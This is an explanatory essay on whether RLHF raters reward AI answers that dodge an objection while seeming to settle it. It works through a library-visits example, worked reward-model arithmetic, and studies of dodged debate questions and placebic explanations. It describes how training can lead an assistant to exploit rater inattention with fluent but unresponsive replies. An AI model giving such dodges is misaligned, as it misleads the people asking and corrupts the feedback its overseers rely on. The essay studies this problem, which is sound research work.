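# Do human raters reward answers that seem to settle an objection without addressing it?

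## What counts as answering an objection, and how ratings train a model

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on people's opinions of their answers. A person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. After many such choices, training shifts the assistant towards the kind of answer that people pick. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is useful because people can often recognise a good answer even when nobody can write down a rule for one. But when people mistakenly pick the worse answer, training shifts the assistant towards that kind of answer too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists, among the field's disputed points, the worry that a trained system may learn to exploit errors in human judgement. One such error would be thinking that a reply has settled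 an objection when it hasn't addressed it.

Suppose the manager of a town library asks an assistant how to bring in more visitors. The assistant suggests opening on Sundays, because the library in the next town started doing so last April and its visits rose by a fifth. The manager objects that the other library also opened a café that month, so no one can tell whether Sunday opening caused the rise. The assistant thanks the manager for thinking so carefully about the plan. It then explains, under clear headings, how Sunday opening could work, with a fair rota for weekend shifts, a story hour for children and a letter to the schools. The advice is sound and every statement in it is true, but it doesn't mention the café.

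A tired manager who reads this may well feel that the matter is closed. That feeling is *apparent resolution*, the reader's sense that an answer has settled the matter, whether or not it has. The reply itself is a *dodge*, an answer to a different question presented as if it answered the one asked. The manager asked whether the Sundays had brought the visitors, and the assistant explained how to run a Sunday. Calling a reply a dodge doesn't imply a motive, since a model or a person can produce one without trying to evade anything.

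### Questions, objections and replies

To explain how the dodge fails, we need an account of what an answer does. Much of the logic of questions starts from three postulates that Hamblin published in 1958 and that Groenendijk and Stokhof restate in their handbook chapter *Questions*. The postulates are that an answer is a statement, that the possible answers to a question exclude one another and together cover every possibility, and that knowing what a question means is knowing what would count as an answer to it. On this view, a question divides the ways the world might be into groups. "Was it the Sundays or the café?" makes four: the Sundays alone raised the visits, the café alone did, both did, or neither did. A complete answer leaves only one group, and a partial answer rules out at least one. If the assistant had replied that the café opened only in June, two months after the visits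 rose, it would have ruled out the two groups in which the café helped cause the April rise. The story hour at eleven is compatible with all four, so the manager who learns of it knows no more about the visits than before.

Requiring an answer to rule out a possibility is too strict for ordinary conversation, though. Suppose the assistant had said that the café has two tables and closes at noon. Logically, that leaves all four possibilities open, but it makes the café a less likely cause, and nobody would call it irrelevant. A looser definition therefore works better. A *responsive answer* is one that bears on the question or objection actually raised, whether or not it is correct. A statement can bear on a question by ruling out one of its possible answers or by making one less likely. This looser definition is harder to apply, because deciding whether a fact bears on a question takes knowledge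 of the world as well as of the words, and two careful readers may disagree.

Whether a reply is responsive is a separate question from whether it is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* entry gives the example of someone who asks who was President of the United States in 1978. "Gerald Ford" is an answer to that question, but a wrong one. Similarly, if the café did open in April, the reply about June is responsive but false, while the dodge is true but unresponsive. A fact-checker could find no errors in the dodge. A reply can also be responsive without being a direct answer. Someone asked whether there was a quorum at the meeting can reply that the meeting did not take place, which denies an assumption of the question. Most theorists distinguish such corrective answers from direct ones, but here they count as equally responsive. For example, "I misread the figures,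 and visits there did not rise" would have addressed the manager's point.

The manager not only asked a question but also gave a reason for not accepting the assistant's argument, so the remark about the café is an objection on any sensible use of the word. Walton (2009), in *Objections, Rebuttals and Refutations*, reports that theorists of argument disagree about whether a question can be an objection. Govier holds that a question purely as such cannot be one. Krabbe lists several kinds of critical reaction, among them the "bound challenge", which, like the manager's remark, raises a specific doubt and offers some reason for it.

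*Defeasible Reasoning*, by Pollock, studied arguments whose premises support a conclusion without guaranteeing it, as in nearly all practical advice. New information can oblige someone to withdraw the conclusion of such an argument, and Pollock calls that information a defeater. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion. For example, someone who has seen only white swans concludes that all swans are white, and then an ornithologist says that some are not. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion. If a reliable friend now says that this ornithologist is incompetent, that removes the reason for relying on the ornithologist's word, but it is not evidence about swans, and the ornithologist may even be right by accident.

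The café objection is an undercutter. The manager accepts that visits rose next door and does not deny that Sunday opening might work, but the objection removes the assistant's reason for thinking it would. If the manager had said that their own library tried Sundays in 2019 and lost visitors, that would have been a rebutting objection. The manager could also have attacked the premise by saying that visits next door never rose and that the library there had merely installed a new counting machine. Pollock's two kinds of objection do not cover that case. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, Modgil and Prakken's tutorial on a formal system for modelling arguments, allows attacks on premises, inferences and conclusions. In its example, someone believes that John was in a London park one morning and infers that he was in London. Jan reports having met John in Amsterdam at about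 that time, which attacks the premise. John is then found to be a suspect in a robbery in the park, and Jan to be his friend, which attacks the inference from Jan's report to where John was.

Undercutters may be the easiest objections to ignore without anyone noticing. They leave open the possibility that the conclusion is true, so a reply can keep discussing Sunday opening without contradicting anything the manager said.

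A responsive reply can concede an objection, refute it, or show that it does not matter. To concede, the assistant would admit that the figures from the next town show little and that it has no better evidence. The reply about June tried to refute the objection. In Pollock's scheme, defeating a defeater restores the original argument, so the friend's remark about the ornithologist restores the case for white swans. The objection would matter little if, for example, a survey of the manager's own town had found that a third of residents would come on Sundays. Pollock's rules allow for this kind of reply too, because a conclusion survives as long as one undefeated argument supports it.

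A dodge most resembles showing that an objection does not matter, since both discuss something other than the café. But the survey gives the manager a reason to open on Sundays that the objection about the café does not weaken, while the rota gives no reason to open. A dodge can also look like a concession. A reply that began "good point about the café" and went on to the rota would mention the objection without answering it. To concede, the assistant has to withdraw a claim or hold it less firmly.

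These three moves are a working list, not settled doctrine. Johnson (2001), in *More on Arguers and Their Dialectical Obligations*, separates which objections an arguer must answer from what makes an answer satisfactory, and takes up only the former. Johnson argues that arguers owe a reply because an audience will want to know how they handle an objection, and would be rational to withhold agreement until it finds out. Aikin argues similarly, from the idea of defeat, that an argument must include replies to objections if it is to justify its hearers in accepting the conclusion. Both are claims about what audiences ought to do. When audiences also give out the rewards, it matters a good deal whether they actually withhold agreement until an objection is answered. If they drop the objection too early, the arguer still has a duty to reply but is not penalized for neglecting it.

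Several other faults are easy to confuse with dodging. A refusal ("I can't say why the visits rose") also leaves the objection standing, but it does so openly, so the manager knows to look elsewhere. Flattery is about the person rather than the point. The library reply opens with mildly flattering thanks, but the same thanks could have introduced an excellent answer, and a curt reply can also dodge. Factual errors can be addressed by checking the facts. The objection that fits a dodge is one Walton adds to the three standard attacks on an argument, that it is irrelevant to the issue under discussion. Walton classes this as a procedural objection because an argument can survive every attack on its premises, inferences and conclusion and still be of no use for the purpose at hand. Someone who checks the library reply only for the usual defects will therefore approve it.

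### From people's choices to a trained model

A *rater* is a person who scores or compares AI answers, for training or evaluation. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how developers use raters' choices to change a model. They start with a language model that already follows instructions. Raters choose between pairs of answers to the same request, and developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, typically a language model with a small extra layer, which takes a request and an answer and returns a single number. The original model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the original model to make high-scoring answers more probable. Raters take no part in this last step; the reward model's scores stand in for their judgments, and Lambert calls this signal "at best a proxy objective".

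A rater's choice applies to the whole reply and doesn't include a reason. The data are therefore the same whether the rater picks the library dodge because it is friendly and well laid out or because it deals with the café. Friendliness is also a large part of what RLHF is meant to produce. Lambert presents style as the most compelling way to understand what RLHF does, and contrasts two replies to someone who is panicking about a presentation. One bluntly says to stop overthinking it, while the other, warmer reply acknowledges the stress and then suggests a practice run. Most people would rightly prefer the second. This preference is a problem only when the warmer reply also leaves something out.

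The usual way to fit a reward model assumes that a rater's choice depends on the difference between two scores. This is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and the sigmoid function σ converts the gap between them, r(A) − r(B), into the probability that a rater chooses A. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons. If raters choose A over B in a share p of comparisons, the average for that pair is smallest when σ of the gap equals p, so the gap is ln(p / (1 − p)). With enough data and flexibility, the reward model therefore reproduces how often raters chose each answer,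 including the times they chose it by mistake.

In the last step the developers do not simply maximise the score. Because the score is a proxy, pushing it too far makes answers worse, so they subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The quantity to maximise is the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the request, y the answer, π the model in training and π_ref the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert rearranges this objective until only one part of it depends on π: a divergence between π and a certain fixed distribution. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible π is therefore that fixed distribution:

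π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. It cancels when we compare two answers to the same request, so the odds of one answer against the other after training are the odds before training multiplied by exp(gap / β).

### When dodging pays

Put the library dodge up against a direct but imperfect reply, which admits in one clumsy paragraph that the café might explain the rise and offers nothing about what to do next. All the figures that follow are invented. Raters who miss the gap in the dodge are left comparing two replies on tone and usefulness, and they pick the dodge 73% of the time. Raters who notice the gap pick it 5% of the time. If a share q of the raters notice, the dodge wins

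0.73 × (1 − q) + 0.05 × q = 0.73 − 0.68q

of all comparisons. That comes to one half when q is 0.23 / 0.68, or about 34%. With fewer noticing than that, the dodge wins overall.

If 20% of raters notice the dodge, it wins 59% of comparisons, and the reward model learns to score it slightly higher, by ln(0.594 / 0.406), or about 0.38. Suppose the starting model produces one dodge for every ten direct replies and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a dodge by exp(0.38 / 0.1), or about 45, raising them from 1:10 to about 4.5:1. If the model gave only these two kinds of reply, the share of dodges would rise from 9% to 82%.

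| Raters who notice | Comparisons the dodge wins | Reward gap in its favour | Odds of dodge to direct reply after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 0.67 | 83 to 1 |
| 20% | 59% | 0.38 | 4.5 to 1 |
| 30% | 53% | 0.10 | 1 to 3.5 |
| 40% | 46% | −0.17 | 1 to 54 |

The outcome is very sensitive to q. At 30%, the dodge is still the rarer reply after training, although its odds against its rival have nearly tripled. At 40%, it has almost disappeared. Making the raters who notice more severe would have a limited effect, because each comparison counts as one choice however strongly the rater feels. Even if those raters never picked the dodge, it would still win most comparisons whenever fewer than about 32% of raters noticed. The result also depends on the strength of the penalty. If β were 1 instead of 0.1, the same gap of 0.38 would move the odds only from 1:10 to about 1:7.

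The formula describes the end point of an ideal optimisation, which real training runs may not reach, so these figures are not a forecast. A reward model also generalises from many pairs of replies instead of learning the gap for each pair in isolation. It might learn from other requests to score direct answers higher, which would help the direct reply here, or it might be so insensitive to the question that it can't distinguish a dodge from an answer. The two groups of raters in the example also want opposite things, and a single score can only blend their preferences. The arithmetic does show that training can favour dodges even if no rater likes dodging. It is enough that most raters don't notice the dodge and that it is a little more pleasant to read.

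Two common variations on the method don't remove the problem either. Direct preference optimisation trains the assistant on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but Lambert derives it from the same formula for the best policy, so the same calculation applies to its ideal end point. Developers also replace human raters with an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to score or compare answers, and q is then the rate at which the judge notices. Lambert reports that most of the popular datasets for direct preference optimisation and related methods now come from such judges.

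### What a decisive study would have to separate

To settle the question, an experiment would need to vary independently four things that tend to move together in real answers. One is responsiveness, which can be varied by pairing the same objection with some replies that address it and some that dodge it. Another is fluency, because raters who seem to prefer a dodge may only prefer its prose. Both kinds of reply should therefore come in polished and clumsy versions. Some of the dodges should also repeat the manager's own words about the café, so that raters cannot identify a responsive reply just by looking for those words.

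Correctness is harder to handle. If the direct reply contains a mistake, a rater may have good reason to choose the dodge, so the choice is not evidence that the rater failed to notice the dodge. The design therefore needs both correct and incorrect direct replies, and dodges made of both true and false statements.

The last factor is how easily raters can notice a dodge. One group would see the exchange as raters normally do. A second group would have the objection in front of them while they read, or would have to restate it in their own words before choosing. If dodges lost their advantage only in the second group, inattention would be the likely explanation. If dodges kept their advantage there too, the raters would be placing a low value on having the objection answered, which calls for a different fix. The experimenters should ask both groups whether the reply settled the matter, as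 well as which reply they prefer, because people can prefer a reply while knowing that it missed the point.

Even that would cover only the raters. To test the claim about training, the experimenters would also have to train one model on each group's choices, put new objections to both models, and count the dodges. Most of the relevant research tests only part of this chain. The arithmetic above depends most on the share of people who notice a dodge, which psychologists have studied on its own in listeners.

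## Listeners who did not notice a dodged question

Rogers and Norton (2011), in *The Artful Dodger*, built four experiments around one answer in a mock political debate. The first candidate answers a question about education directly. The moderator then asks the second candidate for his main concerns about health care, the country's drug problem or, in one experiment, the War on Terror. The second candidate always gives the same reply. He says that he is glad of the question, that America faces many challenges, that the costs of care and insurance keep rising, and that his "main concern" is that people are not getting the health care they need. This reply answers the question about health care but dodges the other two while echoing their wording. Because only the question changes, any difference in how listeners react to the reply has to come from the question.

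The subject of the reply is fairly easy to identify. When Rogers and Norton showed 48 other people the reply in writing and asked which of four questions it fitted best, 94% chose the one about health care.

### What listeners recalled and how they rated the speaker

In the first experiment, 333 people watched a four-minute video online and then picked the question the second candidate had been asked from four options: education, health care, the drug problem and the War on Terror. Among viewers with no special instructions, 88% chose correctly when he had answered the health care question, and 39% when he had dodged the drug question. Rogers and Norton told another group to attend to whether they liked the speakers, and 78% of them chose correctly after the answer and 25% after the dodge. They told a third group to check whether the speakers answered their questions, and 69% of that group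 recalled the drug question after the dodge. Most viewers who got the drug question wrong believed that the moderator had asked about health care, and they made up 40% of everyone who saw the dodge across the three groups. People who had voted in the 2008 presidential election did no better than people who hadn't.

In the second experiment (243 people, sound only) and the third (275 people, video), listeners also rated the candidate before the recall test. They scored him from 1 to 6 on how much they trusted him, how much they liked him, and how honest and how capable he seemed, and Rogers and Norton combined the four scores. The third experiment included a new version in which he answers the health care question in the same words but with pauses, "um"s and "uh"s.

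| Experiment | What listeners heard | Recalled the question | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Health care question, answered | 82% | 3.46 |
| 2 | Drug question, dodged | 54% | 3.28 |
| 2 | War on Terror question, dodged | 70% | 2.75 |
| 3 | Health care question, answered fluently | 84% | 3.31 |
| 3 | Drug question, dodged fluently | 67% | 3.24 |
| 3 | Health care question, answered haltingly | 84% | 2.78 |

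Dodging the drug question cost the candidate nothing measurable in either experiment. A small cost is still possible. With 82 and 87 listeners in the two groups, the gap of 0.18 in the second experiment is compatible with a slight advantage for the dodger and also with a true penalty of about half a point. Dodging the War on Terror question did lower his rating, by roughly half a standard deviation. (Rogers and Norton put the effect at more than one standard deviation, but the means and standard deviations they report do not support that.)

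The third experiment comes closest to the choice between the smooth library dodge and the clumsy direct reply. Its fluent dodge scored 3.24 and its halting answer 2.78. No listener heard both, so none compared them as a rater in RLHF would. But if the ratings follow a bell curve, a random listener to the dodge would give a higher score than a random listener to the halting answer about 61% of the time. A preference of that size among raters would be enough to favour dodging in training.

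In the fourth experiment, 288 people watched the videos from the first experiment, and for half of them the text of the question stayed on the screen during the answer. Displaying the text raised recall of the question from 39% to 88% after the dodge and from 85% to 95% after the true answer. Television networks sometimes display questions this way. Rogers and Norton recommend the practice but warn that a vague caption such as "the economy" might help a dodger whose answer fits the caption but not the question.

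### Why a listener might miss a dodge

Rogers and Norton's explanation starts from Grice, a philosopher of language, who argued that people in conversation assume cooperation. They expect a speaker to say enough and to be truthful, clear and relevant. A listener who assumes a reply is relevant has no reason to check until it strays too far from the question to keep assuming so. Checking also takes attention, which is limited. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, people counting basketball passes failed to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game. Rogers and Norton suggest that people watching a stranger speak are similarly busy working out whether they like and trust him.

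If that is right, listeners without instructions should behave like listeners told to judge the speaker. Of the listeners without instructions, 39% recalled the drug question, compared with 25% of those told to judge the speaker. The difference was not statistically significant, and Rogers and Norton count this as support. The support is weak because a 14-point gap between groups of about 50 people can't show that both groups were doing the same thing. Rogers and Norton themselves call for more research on the causal pathway.

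They also suggest that memory may play a part. A listener may hear the question correctly, but the answer may then change what the listener remembers. This would do little harm if people rating AI answers can look back at the request, but they may never do so if they assume that the answer is relevant.

### Recalling a question is not the same as noticing a dodge

Comparing 88% with 39% overstates how much the dodge affected memory. Listeners who forgot the health care question could work it out from the answer, but those who forgot the drug question and tried the same thing would choose the wrong one. The two dodges in the second experiment make a fairer comparison, because the answer didn't help listeners recall either question. In that experiment, 70% correctly identified the War on Terror question and 54% the drug question, a gap of 16 points instead of 49.

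Guessing inflates all the recall figures. With four options, a person who remembers nothing will be right a quarter of the time, and the people attending to how much they liked the speakers were right exactly that often. Blind guessing can't fully explain the results, though, because so many of the wrong answers were "health care". Across the first experiment, 45% of those who saw the dodge chose correctly, 40% chose health care, and about 15% chose one of the other two options. If the guessers chose evenly among all four, 7 or 8 of the 45 points came from luck, and a little under 40% really remembered.

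A more serious problem with both remedies is that they could have improved recall of the question without helping anyone notice the dodge. Rogers and Norton told the people who were checking for dodges that they would be tested on the moderator's questions, which gave them a reason to memorise the questions whether or not they compared them with the answers. In the fourth experiment, the caption gave viewers longer to learn the question, so someone who read a line about drugs throughout the speech would pass the recall test even without realising that the speech was about something else. Ratings would have helped to settle this, since viewers should rate a dodger lower when a caption exposes the dodge, but Rogers and Norton did not collect any in that experiment.

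Noticing the dodge would not necessarily have lowered the ratings. In the second experiment, listeners who remembered the War on Terror question rated the candidate much lower than those who had forgotten it (a correlation of −0.49). Among listeners who heard the drug question, just over half remembered that it was about drugs, and they rated the candidate about as highly as the others did (a correlation of 0.08). Some may have remembered the question without comparing it with the answer. Others may have compared the two and generously taken the answer as relevant to drugs, since people who can't afford medical care can't afford treatment for addiction either. Others may have noticed the dodge and not minded.

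In the library example, dodging stopped helping once about a third of raters noticed, assuming that raters who notice a dodge nearly always reject it. In the four experiments, between 39% and 67% of listeners without special instructions or a caption recalled the drug question, which is more than a third. Yet in the two experiments with ratings, listeners rated the dodger about as highly as the candidate who answered. If raters of AI answers behave like these listeners, they will need a reason to count a dodge against the answer as well as a reminder of the question.

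### Later studies of political audiences

No independent team appears to have repeated these experiments directly, but the communication researcher David Clementson has studied the same kind of audience. *Effects of Dodging Questions* (Clementson, 2018) showed viewers videos of an actor they took for a real politician. He either answered every question or dodged one by changing the subject or saying "no comment". Both evasions made him seem less trustworthy to about 200 students and about 200 older adults, according to a summary in *Politicians* (Fradera, 2017). This fits the penalty Rogers and Norton found for the War on Terror dodge, if viewers could see that he had changed the subject. Clementson's further analysis suggested that noticing a dodge lowered trust and that low trust made people more likely to notice one. Viewers who supported either main party were more likely than unaffiliated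 viewers to spot the change of subject.

If people are less likely to notice a dodge from a source they trust, raters could miss more dodges from an assistant with a good reputation. Nobody has shown this for AI answers, but an experimenter could test it by showing raters the same dodge under the names of a respected model and an obscure one.

How much listeners notice also depends on how researchers ask. Clementson and Xie (2022), in *Are presidential candidates impervious to deception detection?*, showed 294 American voters an interview with a candidate who was either honest or deceptive. When the voters listed their thoughts freely, most did not mention deception, but on rating scales they reported distrust and suspicion. The study concerned deception in general, not only dodging, but it suggests that a rater asked simply "which answer is better?" may pass over a fault they would report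 if asked about it directly.

Direct questions can also produce false alarms. Candidates in US presidential debates often accuse each other of evasion, but Clementson found that they usually do answer (Ohio State News, *No, presidential candidates don't usually dodge tough questions*). Many of the accusations came when a candidate was trying to answer a question on which the country was closely divided. An answer that takes no firm side can still address the question, and a rater primed to look for dodges could mark it down unfairly. An accusation doesn't necessarily change an audience's mind, either. *Effects of partisan bias on perceptions of evasion* (Clementson and Xie, 2020) reports an experiment with 250 voters, who reacted much the same whether or not a journalist from their own side's channel accused a politician of evasion.

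### People who read AI answers

A person who rates AI answers is more likely to notice a dodged question than someone watching a debate. The rater can reread the answer and usually has the request on the same screen. There is also no candidate to judge, although a warm or confident style may still leave an impression. The written pretest is encouraging too, since 94% of readers could tell what the answer was about. But those readers had been asked to match the answer to a question, while a rater who is asked for a preference has to think of doing so unprompted.

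Rogers and Norton's listeners were also bystanders. Rogers and Norton expect that someone with a stake in the answer might be more alert, but add that taking part in a conversation also uses up attention. Galantucci and Roberts (2014), in *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?*, tested people who were taking part in a conversation. Pairs of students in separate rooms chatted by text for 15 minutes about a cartoon. Four times, for 30 seconds each, the software secretly connected each student to someone from another pair, who were discussing a different cartoon. Afterwards each student could win $3 by saying correctly whether some of the messages had come from a stranger.

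In a task about finding differences between two versions of the cartoon, 8 of 19 students failed to detect the swaps. When students discussed which of the famous people in the cartoon they would like to spend a day with, 5 of 15 failed. Galantucci and Roberts had earlier described such a mix-up to 20 students and professors, all of whom expected the recipient to notice. The samples are small, and some of those who "noticed" were probably just suspicious, since 6 of 20 students whose chats had run normally also reported strangers' messages. Still, people seem able to overlook an irrelevant written reply in their own conversation, even with the earlier messages in front of them.

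Four other people did much better with the same transcripts. Galantucci and Roberts explained the swaps to them and asked them to sort the transcripts, with no time limit. These judges misclassified 1 of the 20 swapped chats from the first task and 4 of the 20 from the second. They had no memory test to prepare for, so their success is better evidence than Rogers and Norton's first experiment that looking for irrelevance helps people find it. Ordinary raters are probably somewhere between the judges and the chatting students, because they have time to read and no conversation to keep up, but nobody has told them that something may be wrong.

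Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran a test of this kind on chatbot answers, as an attention check in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They paid crowdworkers to score model-written summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and included some outputs that the same model had written for a different request. The crowdworkers scored the misplaced output below the competing one more than 97% of the time. This suggests that raters notice grossly irrelevant answers, but a description of the wrong product is more like the War on Terror dodge than the one about drugs. The library reply, which discusses Sunday opening throughout, would be much harder to catch.

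Hosking and colleagues also found that crowdworkers overlooked more factual errors when an answer sounded assertive, but assertiveness had no significant effect on how often they marked an answer as irrelevant. The crowdworkers wrongly marked the misplaced outputs as less factual and more self-contradictory, perhaps because a bad impression in one respect affected their other ratings. A good impression could affect ratings in the same way, making raters more likely to accept a pleasant answer as relevant even when it dodges the question.

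*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) tests LLM judges partly on answers to a neighbouring question. For two groups of items in its hard, "adversarial" set, the researchers had a model answer a closely related but different instruction from the one given. In one of these groups, a weaker model wrote the right answer and a stronger model the wrong one, so the wrong one tended to look better, much like the fluent dodge and the halting answer in the debate. On the whole adversarial set, which also contains wrong answers made in other ways, judges built on ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Falcon did worse than chance, and even the best judge built on GPT-4 fell well short of expert human annotators. So experts who are judging whether an answer follows its instruction can probably recognise written dodges that stay close to the topic. How often ordinary raters do so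 when asked only which answer they prefer remains unmeasured.

Newer LLM judges are more capable, but the weaker ones often report evasion when the flaw is something else. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted one flaw in each of several hundred chatbot conversations and asked 21 models to identify it from a list of seven types. One type was evasion, where a reply hedges or drifts around the central claim and offers peripheral details. The weakest judge chose evasion about 42 percentage points too often, while the strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, came within 2 points of the true share for every type. Tang and colleagues conclude that weak judges fall back on "evasion" when they can't work out what is wrong. Developers who use such a judge to penalise dodges would therefore penalise many answers with other faults.

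Ordinary users seem to mark down replies that are deliberately vague. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people to play someone with a given motive for a request, read a chatbot's reply and rate it straight away. Some replies were open refusals. Others sounded cooperative but were deliberately vague, without admitting to a refusal. The vague replies lowered people's positive ratings less than half as much as flat refusals did, but they still scored below full answers. These readers had the request fresh in mind and were at least pretending to need the answer, which may be why, unlike the debate audience, they did not treat an answer and a non-answer alike. A vague reply may also be easier to recognize as a non-answer than the health care speech, which was substantive but on the wrong subject.

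Zheng and colleagues had five reward models and an LLM judge score the same kinds of reply. They often scored the vague reply below every open refusal, the reverse of the users' order. A reward model could therefore discourage this kind of evasion more strongly than the people whose preferences it is supposed to represent would.

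## Explanations that satisfied people without teaching them anything

The candidate who dodged the drug question gave his audience information on the wrong subject, but a speaker can also stay on the subject and tell people nothing new. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, tested this on 120 adults about to use a photocopier in a New York university library. Just before each person put in the money, a researcher walked up and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request: "Excuse me, I have 5 pages. May I use the xerox machine?" With others, the researcher added either "because I'm in a rush" or "because I have to make copies".

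Having to make copies is an empty reason for using a photocopier, since hardly anyone uses one for anything else. Langer and colleagues called such information "placebic", by analogy with a placebo. A *placebic explanation* has the form of an explanation but gives the reader no new information.

The favour counted as small if the researcher had fewer pages to copy than the person at the machine, and as large if the researcher had more.

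| Favour | Agreed with no reason | Agreed with the empty reason | Agreed with the real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Large | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than no reason at all when the favour was large. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often follow a script of agreeing to a favour when given any reason. They start to consider what the reason is once agreeing would take some effort.

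The groups in this famous experiment were tiny. If five of the people who accepted the empty reason had refused, the reason would have had no effect. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), puts the advantage of the empty reason for small favours at 33 percentage points, with a standard error of 14. The contrast between small and large favours is less certain, at 33 points with a standard error of 19. The data suggest, but don't establish, that the empty reason stopped working when the request was large.

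Replications are few and mixed. Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018), in *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, knew of only one published direct replication, by Key and colleagues in 2009. The empty reason and the real one each raised compliance by about two-thirds of a standard deviation in that study, although the researchers had to exclude 34 of their 163 participants. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, also approached people at copying machines but did not reproduce the original result. People gave way less often to "because I don't want to wait" than to "because I feel really sick", so they must have been listening to the reason. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

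Heino and colleagues studied 280 Finnish vocational students who had agreed to wear an activity monitor for a week. Half got daily text reminders that began with a reason ("Because your participation is precious..."), and the other half got plain reminders. The reasons made no detectable difference to how long the students wore the monitor. Because the reasons were vague rather than empty, and the students had already agreed to the task, the result is little evidence about empty reasons for small favours. But it does count against the popular idea that the word "because" is persuasive in itself.

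Langer and colleagues had less success with written requests, which matters here because AI answers are written. They mailed a pointless five-question survey to doctors and to people picked from the telephone directory. Doctors returned 55% of the surveys when the covering letter had what the researchers took to be a familiar form, such as a signed request, and 32% when it did not. The other recipients returned 20% with the familiar form and 37% without it. Langer and colleagues later suggested that office workers were used to a different kind of letter.

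The photocopier experiment recorded whether people let a stranger go first, not whether the reason satisfied them. Someone who agreed may have thought the reason silly but not minded waiting. The people at the photocopier also weren't trying to learn anything, unlike the library manager who asked about the café.

### Learning when to claim a pension

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) measured both what people learned from explanations and how much they liked them. The explanations were about Social Security, the American state pension, which people can start claiming at any age from 62 to 70. Those who start later get larger monthly payments but fewer of them. The best age depends on how long a person will live and, for couples, on both partners' circumstances.

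The 189 participants, recruited online, formed three groups of 63. Each person saw ten practice problems describing single people or couples and chose an age at which each person should claim. The screen then showed the best ages and how many years off the choices were. Two of the three groups also saw an explanation attributed to an "AI agent" but written by the researchers. Since everyone saw the correct ages, nobody needed the explanation to judge whether the agent was right, and it could only help with the next problem.

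When a single person's best choice was to file at 70, the placebic explanation was "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." The participant already knew this, because the task was to find the age with the highest total payout and the screen had just shown that it was 70. The informative explanation, which Shymanski and colleagues call "actionable", began with "This person has a long lifespan, so they should file later" and added that waiting increases the monthly payments, which gave participants a rule they could apply to someone else.

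Participants then answered ten test problems that came without explanations. For each age they chose, they earned a bonus that fell by a quarter of its maximum for every year of error.

| Explanations during practice | Mean error in practice | Mean error in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 years | 2.87 years |
| Placebic | 3.36 years | 3.05 years |
| Informative | 2.95 years | 2.52 years |

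People who had read informative explanations were about half a year more accurate in the test than those who had read placebic ones (p = .0025). Their advantage over the group with no explanations was smaller and not significant at the usual threshold (p = .07), though they earned significantly higher bonuses than that group (p = .036). The two measures can disagree because the bonus reflects how often people came close, while the mean error also depends on how badly they missed. A choice four years off and a choice eight years off both earned nothing. The evidence that informative explanations beat placebic ones is therefore firmer than the evidence that they beat none. In an earlier experiment with chess puzzles, Shymanski and colleagues also found that people learned more from informative explanations than from placebic ones.

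### Were the two kinds of explanation equally satisfying?

After the test, participants rated their agreement with several statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Three of these measured satisfaction with the agent, and the two groups that had read explanations scored nearly the same. But a non-significant difference doesn't show that two groups are alike, so Shymanski and colleagues ran an *equivalence test*.

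In such a test, the researchers first choose the smallest difference that would matter to them, in this case half a point. They then test two hypotheses: that the informative explanations are ahead by at least half a point, and that the placebic ones are. If the data count strongly enough against both, the researchers conclude that any true difference is smaller than half a point. The published statistics imply that the informative explanations were ahead by about 0.05 of a point, with a standard error of about 0.27. The gap between that difference and the half-point limit, measured in standard errors, is

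(0.50 − 0.05) / 0.27 ≈ 1.7

The test requires about 1.66, so the result only just passed (p = .048). It would have failed with a limit of 0.4. The half-point limit is about a third of a standard deviation here, so "equivalent" is compatible with a modest real difference.

Only one of the three statements mentioned the explanations ("I was satisfied with the AI agent's explanations"). The other two were about enjoying the agent and enjoying the collaboration. Someone who found the agent pleasant could agree with both without feeling that it had explained anything.

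Another three statements covered explanatory power, for example whether the explanations "helped me understand the scenarios better". This is closer to apparent resolution, but the results were inconclusive. Shymanski and colleagues could show neither that the scores differed (p = .09) nor that they were equivalent (p = .42). Their statistics imply that the informative explanations scored about 0.44 of a point higher, but the true difference could plausibly be anything from zero to nearly a full point. Participants may well have noticed, to some extent, which explanations taught them something.

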